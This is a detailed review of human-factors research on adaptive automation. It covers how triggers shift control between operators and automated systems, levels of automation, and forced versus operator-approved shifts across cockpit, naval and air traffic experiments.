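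| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Both detectors must agree | 64% | 96% | 64% |
| Either detector is enough | 96% | 64% | 23% |

Requiring two detectors to agree before control shifts makes false shifts rarer, but the system misses more overload or detects it later. Letting either detector trigger a shift has the opposite effect. Requiring agreement probably helps less than it would if the detectors' errors were independent, which they rarely are. For example, a change in heart rate after physical effort might mislead two detectors that both rely on the heart. Combining detectors that use different kinds of evidence should help more, because they tend to be wrong for different reasons.

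De Greef and Arciszewski give practical reasons for such a combination in *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*. Bodily signals lag behind the demands that cause them. Performance data are sparse because few important events occur per minute, and reaction times vary widely. Their system also considers the contacts on the display, which can indicate how much work is coming before performance suffers.

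They examined this combination with eight officers of the Royal Netherlands Navy. The smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous contacts than the conventional warfare scenarios, and officers responded more slowly and built up a larger backlog in them. Yet they did not rate their workload higher. The researchers think the officers kept their effort comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship. One officer said his rating should have been at the maximum much of the time, because he had not finished the work. A trigger based only on how loaded people feel could have missed the slower responses and the backlog.

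These data came from sessions without adaptive automation, so they do not show how many shifts would have been false or late. Officers performed better with adaptive automation in other sessions, but its triggers relied mainly on performance and less on the estimate of demand.

A hybrid system can avoid a sharp threshold by using fuzzy logic, which can treat workload as partly "high" and partly "moderate". In *Real-time adaptive automation system based on identification of operator functional state*, Ting, Mahfouf and colleagues (2010) combined heart-rate variability with a task load index to predict performance in a simulated cabin air management system. A fuzzy rule then adjusted the level of automation. They report a "promising improvement in performance" among volunteers.

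To prevent late shifts, a system can also consider upcoming tasks. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, built an assistant for military helicopter crews that identifies the crew's current and future tasks and their workload, and can then choose how far to intervene. Such a system has to predict the crew's next tasks correctly, and the Delft experiment showed how easily software can misread what a person intends to do.

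None of these results establishes that hybrid triggers reduce false or late shifts. Better performance is not enough evidence, because automation generally improves performance over manual work unless it fails, as Le Blanc and Oxstrand point out. A direct test would compare a hybrid rule with each of its component triggers under the same demands and count how often each shifted control unnecessarily or too late.

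## Which tasks shift and for how long

The designer must choose which tasks the machine takes over and for how long, in addition to the trigger and switching rule that determine when control shifts. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) lists the choice of functions among the important design decisions, along with who decides when to invoke the automation.

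In the cockpit simulation, a system could help an overloaded person by taking over the fuel pumps entirely. It could also do only part of the job, such as highlighting a tank whose level is falling, forecasting when the tank will run low, recommending a pump, or switching on the pump the person has chosen. These four kinds of help match the stages of work Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished in 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out.

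A design scheme in Morrison's Navy collection also lets the pilot keep the task but do it differently, for example by voice instead of by hand. The scheme separates stable tasks from dynamic ones. Watching the meters is stable because a stray pointer always calls for the same response, while managing fuel is dynamic because the right pump depends on the other pumps and tanks. This difference probably matters when a task returns to the operator. The operator can resume watching the meters simply by reading them, but needs to know which pumps have failed and what the computer was doing about it to resume managing the fuel.

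Morrison and his co-authors suggested that the machine should take the harder or less rewarding tasks, since pilots tend to favour the others. They also suggested evening out the difficulty of tasks so that pilots interact equally with all of them and stay aware of each. These guidelines can conflict, because if the machine always takes the hardest task, the pilot has the least contact with the task that is hardest to follow.

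### How long the machine keeps a task

Researchers use "cycle length" both for how long each spell of automation lasts and for the share of the total time that it takes up. Suppose the automation is on for *a* minutes and then off for *m* minutes, over and over. Then

- the share of time under automation is *a* / (*a* + *m*)
- the number of shifts per hour is 120 / (*a* + *m*)

If automation is on for ten minutes and off for ten minutes, it runs half the time and control shifts six times per hour. In the fastest schedule that Scallen and colleagues tested, which switched every 15 seconds, automation also ran half the time, but control shifted at a rate of 240 times per hour.

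Researchers have not agreed on a boundary between short and long cycles, and Morrison and his co-authors thought it depended on the task. The Navy researchers called ten-minute spells "short-cycle", although the shortest spells in the experiment by Scallen and colleagues lasted 15 seconds. Parasuraman and colleagues expected long periods of automation to make operators more likely to lose skill or rely on an outdated picture of the task. Shorter spells leave the operator less to catch up on but require more shifts of control.

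### Level of automation and time under automation

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both what the computer did and how long it did it. Participants eliminated targets that moved across a display while monitoring a gauge. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, apparently describes the same experiment, with thirty participants and five levels of automation. The levels come from a ten-level scale that Kaber and Endsley developed earlier.

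| Level | Monitors | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The computer helped at one of these levels for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and participants worked by hand for the rest. The researchers compared these arrangements with manual control throughout and automation throughout. They measured awareness with SAGAT, freezing the simulation to ask participants questions.

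The level of automation was the main influence on awareness and on how well people handled the targets. People performed best at the low level, batch processing, in which they made the decisions and the computer carried them out. Awareness was higher at the intermediate levels, but performance was no better and workload was no lower.

The share of time under automation mainly affected how much work the targets seemed to involve and how well people monitored the gauge. People monitored the gauge better when the computer helped with the targets for longer. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the help freeing people's attention. They suggested that longer spells of automation than researchers had previously studied might benefit the whole system.

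The effect of the level of automation depended on how much of the time it was on. Averaged across levels, performance was best when the automation was on throughout, and averaged across shares of time, it was best with batch processing. But batch processing was not at its best when it was on throughout, as it would have been if the two effects were additive. A designer therefore can't assume that the best level from one experiment and the best duration from another will work well together.

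According to the dissertation, the share of time people spent working by hand had little effect on their awareness. This casts doubt on the idea that manual work keeps people aware. If awareness depended mainly on the amount of recent manual work, people who worked by hand 80% of the time should have been clearly more aware than people who did so 40% of the time. Manual work may still help up to some amount, and 40% of the time could have been enough to reach it.

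The benefit of batch processing may also depend on the automation working properly. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had thirty people work at various levels of automation and made the automation fail several times. During normal operation, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer selected among the options, although performance was only slightly better. A level that looks best in a trial without failures could therefore be a poor choice for an operator who may have to take over suddenly.

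The 2004 experiment switched participants between manual and automated work on predetermined schedules, regardless of how they were doing, so it does not show how people respond to a live trigger. It also cannot show which function caused a change in awareness, because the levels of automation differ in more than one function. For example, when the level changes from batch processing to shared control, the computer starts helping to generate options and the person starts helping to carry them out.

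### Ten minutes by hand and ten minutes automated

The Navy's experiment with fixed ten-minute spells of automation varied which task the computer took over. The 24 young adults were split into four groups of six. For three of the groups, the computer ran either the tracking, the meters or the fuel during the middle ten minutes of each half-hour. The fourth group did an unrelated reaction-time task during those ten minutes. Everyone repeated the half-hour sequence four times over two days.

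Parasuraman and colleagues summarised this experiment in one Navy report and gave the details in another, which focuses on practice. The design and the tracking result are the same in both, so the second report appears to be a fuller account rather than an independent confirmation. The statistics for the other tasks differ somewhat. The faster response to meter faults, for example, is significant in the first report but only borderline in the second.

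The table shows averages over all four sessions. The left pair of columns compares performance on a task that people always did by hand, before and during the automation of another task. The right pair compares manual work before and after the automated period. The two "before" columns differ because the right pair is averaged over all the groups.

| Measure | Before | While another task is automated | Before | After return to manual |
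|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 124.3 | 104.5 | 135.4 | 127.9 |
| Time to respond to a meter fault | 3.57 s | 2.89 s | 3.79 s | 3.47 s |
| Meter faults detected | 86.5% | 93.2% | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Fuel error | 403.1 | 373.1 | 464.4 | 442.9 |

Automating one task improved performance on the others by about 12.5% on average, even though people still had to supervise the automated task. Parasuraman and colleagues considered this supervision essential to a realistic test. Without it, the experiment would only have shown that two tasks are easier than three.

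After the return to manual control, people did slightly better than before on three measures and slightly worse on fault detection, but none of the differences was significant. People were also improving with practice, which could have hidden a small drop in performance caused by the return. To check for this, they can be compared with the group that had no automation, and the researchers found no significant difference between that group and the others. But with only six people in each group, they could have missed a modest drop.

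A brief drop in performance would also be hard to detect, because each score is an average over ten minutes. If a person's tracking error doubled for the first 20 seconds after they took back the joystick and then returned to normal, the ten-minute average would rise by only about 3%. The experiment therefore supports the view that returning a task causes no lasting harm, but it does not rule out several seconds of confusion, which could be serious in a cockpit.

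### Why the benefit shrank with practice

The benefit of automation was statistically reliable only in the first half-hour session. In the three later sessions, automated and manual periods did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. People's manual work improved with practice, but their work during the automated periods improved little or not at all.

This could have happened partly because people had little room for improvement. By the third session, they detected nearly all the meter faults while another task was automated. But Parasuraman and colleagues point out that response times could still have become shorter. They suggest the training was at fault, because participants had practised the tasks only by hand and had never been taught to supervise an automated task while doing others. If so, specific training in supervision might preserve the benefit.

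Participants may also have watched the automation more closely as the experiment went on. The researchers planted irregularities, such as a pump failure that lasted 90 seconds instead of 60, and asked participants how many they had counted. Participants reported about 30% after the first session and nearly 60% after the fourth. The researchers think the questions alerted people to what to look for. If so, closer supervision may have used up some of the attention that the automation had freed at first.

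The counts are only a rough indication of awareness, because a participant who reported two irregularities when there were four scored 50% whether they had seen two real ones or guessed. Still, the counts suggest a trade-off in choosing which task to automate. There was some sign that automating the fuel task helped overall performance most, but people also reported the fewest irregularities in that task. The researchers thought this was probably because the irregularities in the fuel task were harder to see.

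Because the benefit disappeared, results from novices may not apply to experienced operators. An experienced operator who can comfortably handle all the tasks may gain little from handing one over, but still has to supervise it and notice each shift. The benefit might return if the work became harder, but this experiment did not increase the demands from one session to the next.

### Automating one stage of air traffic control

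Researchers at North Carolina State University and NASA automated one stage of work at a time to separate the effects of different functions. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) measured performance and workload in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*. Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005) also measured awareness in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*. Both teams used a simulation called Multitask, but the computer's help at each stage differed between the two versions.

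| Stage | Computer's role in 2002 | Computer's role in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Moves a small viewing window around the radar to find aircraft | Shows each aircraft's route, speed and destination for two seconds as a scan line passes |
| Analysing information | Lists all aircraft with their speed, distance and possible collisions | Lists all aircraft with their speed, distance, destination and conflicts |
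| Deciding | Lists aircraft in order of priority | Warns of conflicts and recommends how to resolve them |
| Acting | Issues the landing clearance once the controller has made contact | Takes control of aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre |

The 2002 team expected people to adapt better to intermittent automation if it helped them acquire information or carry out actions. They based this on earlier research with unreliable decision aids, in which people given information performed better than people given decisions when the aid was wrong. The team reasoned that adaptive automation can resemble unreliable automation because it comes and goes, perhaps without notice. The comparison is imperfect because wrong advice can mislead someone in a way that a missing aid does not.

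The 2002 experiment divided forty students into five groups of eight. Four groups had one stage automated, and the fifth had no automation. The students saw only a small part of the radar at a time. They had to find each aircraft, make contact and issue a clearance before it reached the centre or collided with another. At the same time, they had to correct a gauge whenever its pointer moved out of range.

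Students' scores on the gauge task triggered shifts of control in real time. The researchers calculated the average of each student's gauge scores in training and their standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores varied. When a student's score fell more than one standard deviation below average, the simulation switched to automation, and when it reached one standard deviation above average, the student got the work back. Students received no warning of these shifts. An experimenter changed the mode by pressing a key after hearing a discreet beep in an earpiece, though the students believed the system was doing it.

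During automated periods, students seemed to clear the largest share of aircraft when the computer helped with acting, though the difference between the stages was only marginally significant. They did better on the gauge when the computer helped with acquiring information or acting than when it helped with analysis. In the second of two 20-minute trials, the group with automated action did better during its manual periods than the group that always worked by hand. Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better to shifts in sensing and acting than to shifts in analysis and decision making.

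This conclusion needs some caution because the stages differed in traffic as well as in automation. The simulation showed five aircraft at a time to the groups with help in acquiring information or acting, but six to the groups with help in analysing or deciding. The researchers chose these numbers to balance the workload, using ratings from four people in a pilot study.

The live trigger also makes it hard to compare manual periods fairly. Students in the adaptive groups lost manual control when they were struggling with the gauge and regained it when they were doing well. Their manual periods therefore tended to leave out the most difficult minutes, which the always-manual group's results included. The adaptive groups could have done better because of this, even if the automation had no lasting effect. A fixed schedule avoids this problem because the timing of manual periods does not depend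 on how well the student is doing.

### When the aid makes the trigger worse

Automating analysis had an unexpected effect on the timing of shifts. The automation listed the aircraft in a table, which students apparently had to study to benefit from it. They then had less attention for the gauge, and their scores fell when the automation came on. The switching rule, however, was based on the assumption that automation would relieve them and raise their scores.

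A student who received this help could therefore be stuck with it, because the table made them less likely to get the above-average gauge score they needed to get the work back. Students in this group had significantly fewer shifts than those in the group with automated action. The aid was interfering with the measure that controlled it, so a designer who looked only at the number of shifts might wrongly conclude that the system was stable.

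Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but students reported less time pressure when the computer searched for aircraft than when it helped with analysis or action. Kaber and colleagues suggested that the moving window set the students' pace. Someone who lets the machine set the pace may feel calmer without knowing more about what is happening.

### Awareness at each stage

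Perry and colleagues adapted SAGAT because earlier uses in air traffic control had detected few differences between conditions. Controllers pay more attention to some aircraft than to others, so a low score may reflect questions about aircraft that did not matter at the time. Each time the simulation froze, the experimenter chose the three most important aircraft, starting with any in conflict, and showed participants where they were. Participants then answered nine questions about each aircraft, three for each level of awareness.

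Eight people each completed two half-hour trials with every kind of automation and two with none. The simulation froze three times per trial. As in the earlier experiment, a low gauge score switched the automation on and a good score switched it off.

The results differed by level of awareness:

- **Perception** was significantly better with automated acquisition of information than with any other kind of automation or with manual control throughout.
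- **Comprehension** did not differ significantly between the kinds of automation. Within the adaptive trials, it was higher in manual periods than in automated ones, but the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.062).
- **Projection** showed no significant differences.
- **Total awareness** was significantly better with automated acquisition of information than with automated action, but not significantly better than with the other arrangements.

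Automated acquisition may have improved perception because its scan line showed facts such as speed and destination next to each aircraft on the radar. The table in the analysis condition contained much of the same information but did not improve perception, perhaps because it drew people's eyes away from the radar, as the researchers had feared. If so, perception depends on where a system presents information as well as on which stage it automates.

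Of this experiment's results, the comprehension finding comes closest to showing that manual work keeps people engaged. However, the trigger gave people manual control when their gauge scores were good, so they may have understood more in manual periods because those periods were less busy.

Eight people are also a small sample for general conclusions. They provided about 240 freezes in total, which the analysis appears to have treated largely as separate observations. This makes the results look more certain than they would if the researchers had tested how consistently the eight people differed.

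Experiments differ on which stage of work is best to automate for operator awareness. Perry and colleagues report that in the 2004 experiment, awareness was better when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. In their own experiment, help with decisions gave no such advantage. They had expected their result to differ from the earlier one because their simulation was more complex, but the two experiments also differed in how they triggered shifts and in how many functions they changed at once.

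The results for automated action conflict too. In the 2002 study, the group with automated action did well in manual periods. In the 2005 study, people cleared fewer aircraft in manual periods after automation had helped with action or decisions than after it had helped with information. The 2002 aid only saved a mouse click, so students still chose every aircraft and followed it to the end. The 2005 aid took over all aircraft near the airports, and controllers had to pick them up again when it went off.

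Perry and colleagues thought people might need time to return to their own way of finding conflicts after the decision aid disappeared. But they also report that the automated periods were longer with this aid. Since they counted aircraft and did not calculate a rate, people may have cleared fewer by hand because they had less time for manual work.

Such conflicts strengthen an objection by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a response to an article by Kaber. They question whether the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex work, and whether levels of automation predict enough to be a useful guide. The stage that a designer automates seems to matter, but a label such as "action implementation" covers aids that leave the operator with very different amounts to catch up on.

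According to *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing*, the wider NASA project also aimed to use its awareness measure to develop a trigger for shifts of control. In the 2005 experiment, a trial with 30 minutes of traffic needed another 20 minutes for questions, so the measure was too slow to trigger shifts in a live system. Perry and colleagues called for a way to assess awareness in real time.

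### What a predictable schedule leaves out

The best-supported use of periodic manual control is to counter people's tendency to stop checking a task the computer has been doing for a long time. In the monitoring experiments of the 1990s, ten minutes of manual work helped people catch more faults afterwards, though later studies did not reliably repeat this result. The evidence that periodic manual control improves awareness of the whole situation is much weaker. In the 2004 experiment, the amount of manual time made little difference to awareness, and in the 2005 experiment, people who worked by hand throughout were no better at perceiving the traffic than people with most kinds of automation.

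The scheduled experiments may also underestimate the harm a shift can do. By the second half-hour of the Navy experiment, participants had been through the full sequence and could expect to get the task back after about ten minutes. Someone who expects to take over the tracking can first look at the circle and finish what they are doing with the fuel. A live system might return the tracking while they are dealing with a failed pump.

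The ten-minute spells also ended on schedule whether or not people were busy, whereas a workload trigger shifts a task when the operator is under strain. Operators of a live system are therefore likely to face surprise and high workload together, and an experiment with regular shifts doesn't represent either condition well.

Experiments with live triggers do not fill this gap. Bailey and colleagues compared shifts based on a person's own brain signals with shifts based on someone else's, but neither group had a regular schedule to rely on, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of surprise. In the 2002 air traffic experiment, students performed reasonably well despite unannounced shifts, but the changes were easy to see because a window began to move by itself or a table appeared on the radar. When a shift is less visible, an operator may not realise for some time that the task is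 now theirs.

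## Who approves the shift

An operator who has to approve a shift is less likely to miss it. Arrangements range from shifts that the system carries out alone to shifts that only the operator can start, and they differ mainly in what happens if the operator does not respond.

| Arrangement | What the system does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Forced shift | Moves the task, with or without an announcement | The task moves |
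| Veto | Announces a shift and allows time to object | The task moves |
| Order | Tells the operator to move the task | The task stays where it is, against instructions |
| Voluntary shift | Proposes a shift | The task stays where it is |
| Operator-initiated shift | Waits for the operator | The task stays where it is |

The last row is adaptable automation. The Delft air traffic experiment used a veto for single decisions.

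The right-hand column matters most when the operator is overloaded, because an overloaded operator may be too busy to answer a question about the work. Under a veto, the automation still takes over if the operator doesn't respond, but an operator who missed the announcement is then in the same position as after a forced shift.

### What consent gives and what it costs

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report dated November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues set out the arguments for proposing a shift to the operator and for forcing one, before testing them. Awareness is most vulnerable during a shift, because the operator has to update their picture of who is doing what. A proposal lets them do this in advance. But they also have to notice each proposal, weigh it and respond, and these small decisions add up when they are handling several tasks at once. A forced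 shift removes the decision and works even if the operator is inattentive or incapacitated, which is why advocates of consent usually make an exception for emergencies.

Consent can also correct a trigger's mistakes. In the earlier example, a detector that was right 80% of the time caused 80 warranted shifts and 180 unwarranted ones. If the system only proposed these shifts, and the operator accepted 80% of the warranted proposals and 30% of the unwarranted ones, there would be 64 warranted shifts and 54 unwarranted ones. The share of shifts that were warranted would rise from 31% to 54%.

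This improvement requires the operator to consider 260 proposals, most of them unnecessary. The operator also gets no help in 16 overloads where a forced shift would have provided it. If overload makes the operator miss more proposals and accept only 40% of the warranted ones, help arrives in 32 of the 100 overloads. Consent is therefore most useful when the trigger is unreliable and the operator has attention to spare, but a workload trigger sends its proposals when the operator is already busy.

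Operators may also misjudge when they need help. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023), a review of 14 studies, warns that an operator who controls the automation may not see the need for it until too late, or may be too busy to choose the right level. The Navy's finding that fatigued people used optional automation less often is consistent with this warning.

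### Orders compared with suggestions

*Adaptive Automation of a Dynamic Control Task Based on Workload Assessment*, by Kaber and Riley, reports an early experiment comparing orders to shift control with suggestions to do so. It is the conference version of work they published in a journal in 1999. The researchers used four of the ten students to set the criterion for shifts and the other six for the comparison. These six eliminated moving targets and corrected a gauge when its pointer left the acceptable range, much as in the 2004 experiment on levels of automation.

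The computer tracked how many pointer deviations each student caught. When that number fell more than 20% below the student's level in training, the computer beeped three times and displayed a message to use automation for the targets. When the number recovered, the computer displayed another message to return to manual control. One group had to obey these messages, while the other could ignore them.

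Even students under orders had to read the message and make the change themselves, so they knew about every shift, and the comparison did not include forced shifts. The two groups differed in whether they also had to decide if the computer was right.

During manual periods, students who received orders did significantly better with the targets than those who received suggestions. Kaber and Riley thought that the suggestion group used up attention judging the computer's advice. These students often disagreed with it, and may have kept questioning their decision afterwards.

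During automated periods, students under orders also caught significantly more gauge deviations, which the researchers treated as a sign of lower workload. But they suggest that these students watched the gauge more closely because the orders appeared on the same screen. If so, the higher score reflects where the students were looking and is weak evidence of spare capacity. With only six people, one or two unusually good students could account for much of the difference between the groups. The experiment did not measure awareness.

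Students in the suggestion group paid attention to suggestions to use automation, which Kaber and Riley thought confirmed a decision the students already wanted to make. They paid less attention to suggestions to resume manual control, apparently because they saw no need for it. This troubled the researchers because it suggests that operators may not recognise that they are falling out of the loop. In Montgomery's experiments too, students who could decide when to take the gauges back left them to the computer much of the time.

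Letting operators decide when to take back a task is a particular problem because an operator who has stopped checking the task has little reason to ask for it. In the 1996 monitoring experiment, people monitored better after the system returned the engine task to them without asking. A compromise would be to make the return compulsory but let the operator choose the moment within a minute or so, giving them time to look at the instruments first.

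Clamann got a different result with a larger group of forty people, who worked on a simulated air traffic control task. Their performance on a gauge determined when control should shift. Most had automated help with a single stage of the work, which ranged from acquiring information to acting on it, while a control group had no automation. Each person completed one trial in which the computer suggested shifts and one in which it mandated them.

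In Clamann's experiment, people performed significantly better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation. Clamann had expected suggestions to interfere when the automation helped with analysing information or making decisions, because judging a suggestion adds mental work. There was no evidence that the effect depended on the stage being automated, but the experiment divided forty people among five arrangements, so it could have missed a difference between stages.

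The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because orders worked better in manual periods and suggestions worked better in automated ones. Self-selection may also have helped the suggestions. People who can decline automation tend to accept it when they expect to use it well, so their automated periods may have been more favourable than the mandated ones. Comparing whole trials, including the manual periods, would avoid this bias. Like Kaber and Riley, Clamann studied performance and workload, so neither experiment shows whether consent makes operators more aware.

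### Automation that only the operator can start

Bailey and colleagues measured awareness in the second of their two experiments with extra cockpit instruments. The tasks and the test of instrument readings were the same as in the first, but the second experiment used no brain signals. Half of the 36 students in the analysis could press the space bar to automate the tracking for ten seconds, as often as they liked. Each of the others received the same sequence of shifts as one of these students but could not start any.

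The table also includes the students from the first experiment whose EEG controlled the shifts.

| Measure | Operator starts the shifts | Same shifts, no control | EEG starts the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 73.5 | 60.5 | 58.6 |
| Fuel error | 182.8 | 127.7 | 159.8 |
| Instrument readings recalled | 64% | 71% | 68% |

Students who started the shifts themselves reported significantly higher workload and managed the fuel significantly worse than students who had no control over the shifts, even though the shifts the second group received were timed for someone else. The two groups' awareness did not differ significantly. Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to automate had become an extra task, because the students had to monitor their own performance as well as the instruments.

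The experiment's design probably made this extra task harder than necessary. The researchers set each automated period at ten seconds because that was the average in the first experiment, so a student who wanted a minute of help had to press the space bar six times. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer period, or one the operator could choose, might have worked better.

Workload was also significantly higher for students who started the shifts than for those whose EEG started them, although performance and awareness did not differ significantly. This comparison is weaker because the students took part in separate experiments and only one group wore electrodes. However, the students without control rated their workload similarly in both experiments (63.3 in the first and 60.5 in the second), which makes it less likely that the second was simply more demanding.

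Students typically automated the tracking for only about 7% of the time, though some did so for up to 40%. Those who used the automation more often tracked worse and reported higher workload. Bailey and colleagues suggest that starting the automation distracted them, but students who were already struggling may have asked for more help. The analysis also appears to count each student three times, once per trial, even though they rated their workload only once, which would make the link with workload look more certain than it is.

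Operator-initiated help looks better when it is compared with no help. In a British case study, *Dynamic Function Allocation for Naval Command and Control* (Morgan, Cook and Corbridge, 1998), two Royal Navy officers and two people without naval experience defended a group of ships. In each half-hour scenario, 44 threats arrived in nine raids. Participants assigned all the weapons by hand in one scenario and could pass individual threats to the computer in the other.

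Both officers suffered fewer hits when they could do this, and more of the weapons they assigned by hand destroyed their targets. The officers and one other participant said that under manual control they had lacked time to gather information, so they kept assigning the same weapon even when another was better. Handing some threats to the computer gave them time to study the rest, and they felt more aware of the tactical situation. The fourth participant never used the computer's help because he believed he could do better himself, and he performed about equally well in both scenarios. Four participants are too few for statistical analysis, and their reports show only how aware they felt.

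Experiments on simulated process control compare the two approaches more directly. In one, 36 people trained for three hours on a highly automated plant and then ran it for four hours, with noise for part of that time. The system changed the automation in response to events for one group and in response to poor performance for another. In the third group, only the operator could change it. No arrangement led to clearly better performance.

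*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of research on adaptive automation, found that people's experience of the work did differ depending on how the shift was triggered. Under high stress, operators who controlled the automation themselves managed the plant more actively and felt more confident. Performance-based triggers sometimes made people feel more burdened, tired and anxious than the alternatives did. Johnson suggests that operators may feel corrected by such a shift, and may worry about losing control whenever their performance drops.

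A related process-control experiment with 60 participants left the final choice to the operator under three arrangements: operators could change the automation freely, received prompts, or had to make a choice. All three reduced the harmful effects of noise. Prompts may therefore give operators the benefits of control without requiring them to notice every need for help themselves.

Reviews do not settle which approach is better for awareness. Saghafian and colleagues report that awareness and trust tend to be higher when the operator controls the automation, while performance tends to be better when the system does. They present this as a general pattern, not a statistical result, and rely on a single source for the direct comparison of awareness. They also cite research in which neither approach maximised performance while preserving awareness. Johnson pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive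 automation had a modest average benefit for safety-related measures, including awareness. However, the pooled analysis compared it with manual work or static automation, and counted systems in which the operator started the shifts as adaptive, so it cannot show who should approve them.

### The Army study of forced and voluntary shifts

Vogl and colleagues studied the question with 24 qualified Army aviators and measured all three levels of awareness. The aviators, 23 men and one woman, had an average of about 2,590 flight hours. They worked on the Army's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which they put out warning lights, changed radio settings, tracked a moving circle and managed fuel.

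The trigger was a workload model. The researchers used it to calculate a score for each of the 192 combinations of task states, so the software could look up the aviator's expected workload at any moment. Because the software had the scenario's script, it could also forecast workload five seconds ahead. When the score rose above an upper limit, the system selected the task whose automation would reduce workload most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it selected a task to return to the aviator.

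Under voluntary shifts, the system proposed a change by colouring a switch on the screen. Red meant the aviator should hand the task over, and green meant they should take it back. The aviator made the decision. Under forced shifts, the system made the change itself, and the aviator could neither start nor reverse a change.

The researchers tested each version with and without an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered shifts. Without the panel, aviators had only the switches. Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of the four conditions, in varying order. The automation was deliberately imperfect, with target scores of 85% on tracking and 80% on the other tasks.

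Aviators answered SAGAT questions during each block, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Level of awareness | Forced, reasoning hidden | Voluntary, reasoning hidden | Forced, reasoning shown | Voluntary, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Comprehension was higher under voluntary shifts than forced ones, by 0.15 with the reasoning hidden and 0.25 with it shown. This was the largest effect of consent on any awareness measure in the study (*p* < 0.001). Perception was significantly higher under forced shifts. Projection did not differ overall between forced and voluntary shifts, because scores under voluntary shifts were higher when the reasoning was hidden and lower when it was shown.

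Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary shifts preserve comprehension because operators can anticipate the change and do not have to rebuild their understanding afterwards. They recommend making voluntary shifts the default in Army aviation and reserving forced shifts for emergencies.

### What the comprehension questions measured

Vogl and colleagues quote only one comprehension question: which tasks were automated at any point in the previous round? Aviators who had operated the switches could answer it by remembering their own actions, but those under forced shifts had to notice each change while doing something else. Voluntary shifts would therefore raise the score on this question even if the aviators understood no more about the fuel, the radio or the tracking.

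The question is still useful because an operator who does not know which tasks the machine has been doing may neglect one of their own. The result is good evidence that people remember shifts of control better when they make them. But comprehension also includes understanding the tasks themselves. To test whether consent improves that understanding, the researchers would have to report answers about the automation separately from answers about the tasks.

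The quoted projection question is even less relevant. Participants had to say how many seconds remained until the experimenters next asked them to rate their workload, which happened every 30 seconds. Someone could lose track of this completely and still correctly predict that a fuel tank was about to run low.

The projection scores also look inconsistent. With forced shifts and hidden reasoning, they averaged 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.41, as they would if five of the 24 aviators had scored one and the other 19 had scored zero. In the other three conditions, the standard deviation was between 0.14 and 0.24. The scores for forced shifts with hidden reasoning may therefore come from a single question per person or a different scoring method, which would make them hard to compare with the rest.

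Vogl and colleagues write in their summary that hiding the reasoning improved comprehension and projection. In their own results, average comprehension was higher with the reasoning hidden, but average projection was lower (0.21 and 0.36 with it hidden, 0.72 and 0.54 with it shown). This affects the comparison of shifts because they single out voluntary shifts with hidden reasoning as the best combination for awareness. That combination had the highest comprehension score but the lowest perception score and the second-lowest projection score.

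Averaging the three levels of awareness gives a different ranking. The average is 0.51 for forced shifts and 0.57 for voluntary ones when the reasoning is hidden, and 0.65 for both when it is shown. This measure is crude because it gives equal weight to questions of unequal value, but it shows that the advantage of voluntary shifts depends heavily on which level of awareness one considers most important.

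### Where the aviators looked

Lower perception under voluntary shifts would fit the argument that giving consent takes attention. The example question for this level is about the current state of the warning lights, and an aviator considering a coloured switch may not be looking at them. The study does not establish this explanation, but it shows why a gain in comprehension cannot be treated as a gain in overall awareness.

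The eye-tracking results are also mixed. Vogl and colleagues treat frequent returns of the gaze to the tracking task as a sign of good awareness, and they count this among the benefits of voluntary shifts. But aviators averaged more returns under forced shifts than under voluntary ones (4.08 versus 3.19 when the reasoning was hidden, and 3.05 versus 2.82 when it was shown). A measure of how evenly aviators spread their gaze over the tasks favoured voluntary shifts. Overall, consent had a significant effect on four awareness measures, two favouring voluntary shifts and two favouring forced ones.

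The researchers also tested ten awareness measures together and found a large difference between forced and voluntary shifts. This kind of test can show that the pattern of scores differed, but determining which pattern represents better awareness requires going back to the individual measures.

Aviators spent a smaller share of their looking time on the fuel task while it was automated if shifts were voluntary (averages of 12% and 14%) than if they were forced (18% and 33%). Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, although the aviators' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Less looking could equally be a sign of complacency, because the automation's target score was only 80%, which was a good reason to monitor it.

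### Workload, performance and the limits of the comparison

Asking for consent did not make the work noticeably harder. Average workload ratings were between about 60 and 62 out of 100 in all four conditions, and forced and voluntary shifts did not differ significantly. Control over the automation was a burden in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, possibly because their students had to decide for themselves when they needed help, whereas the Army's system told aviators when to consider a shift and which task to move.

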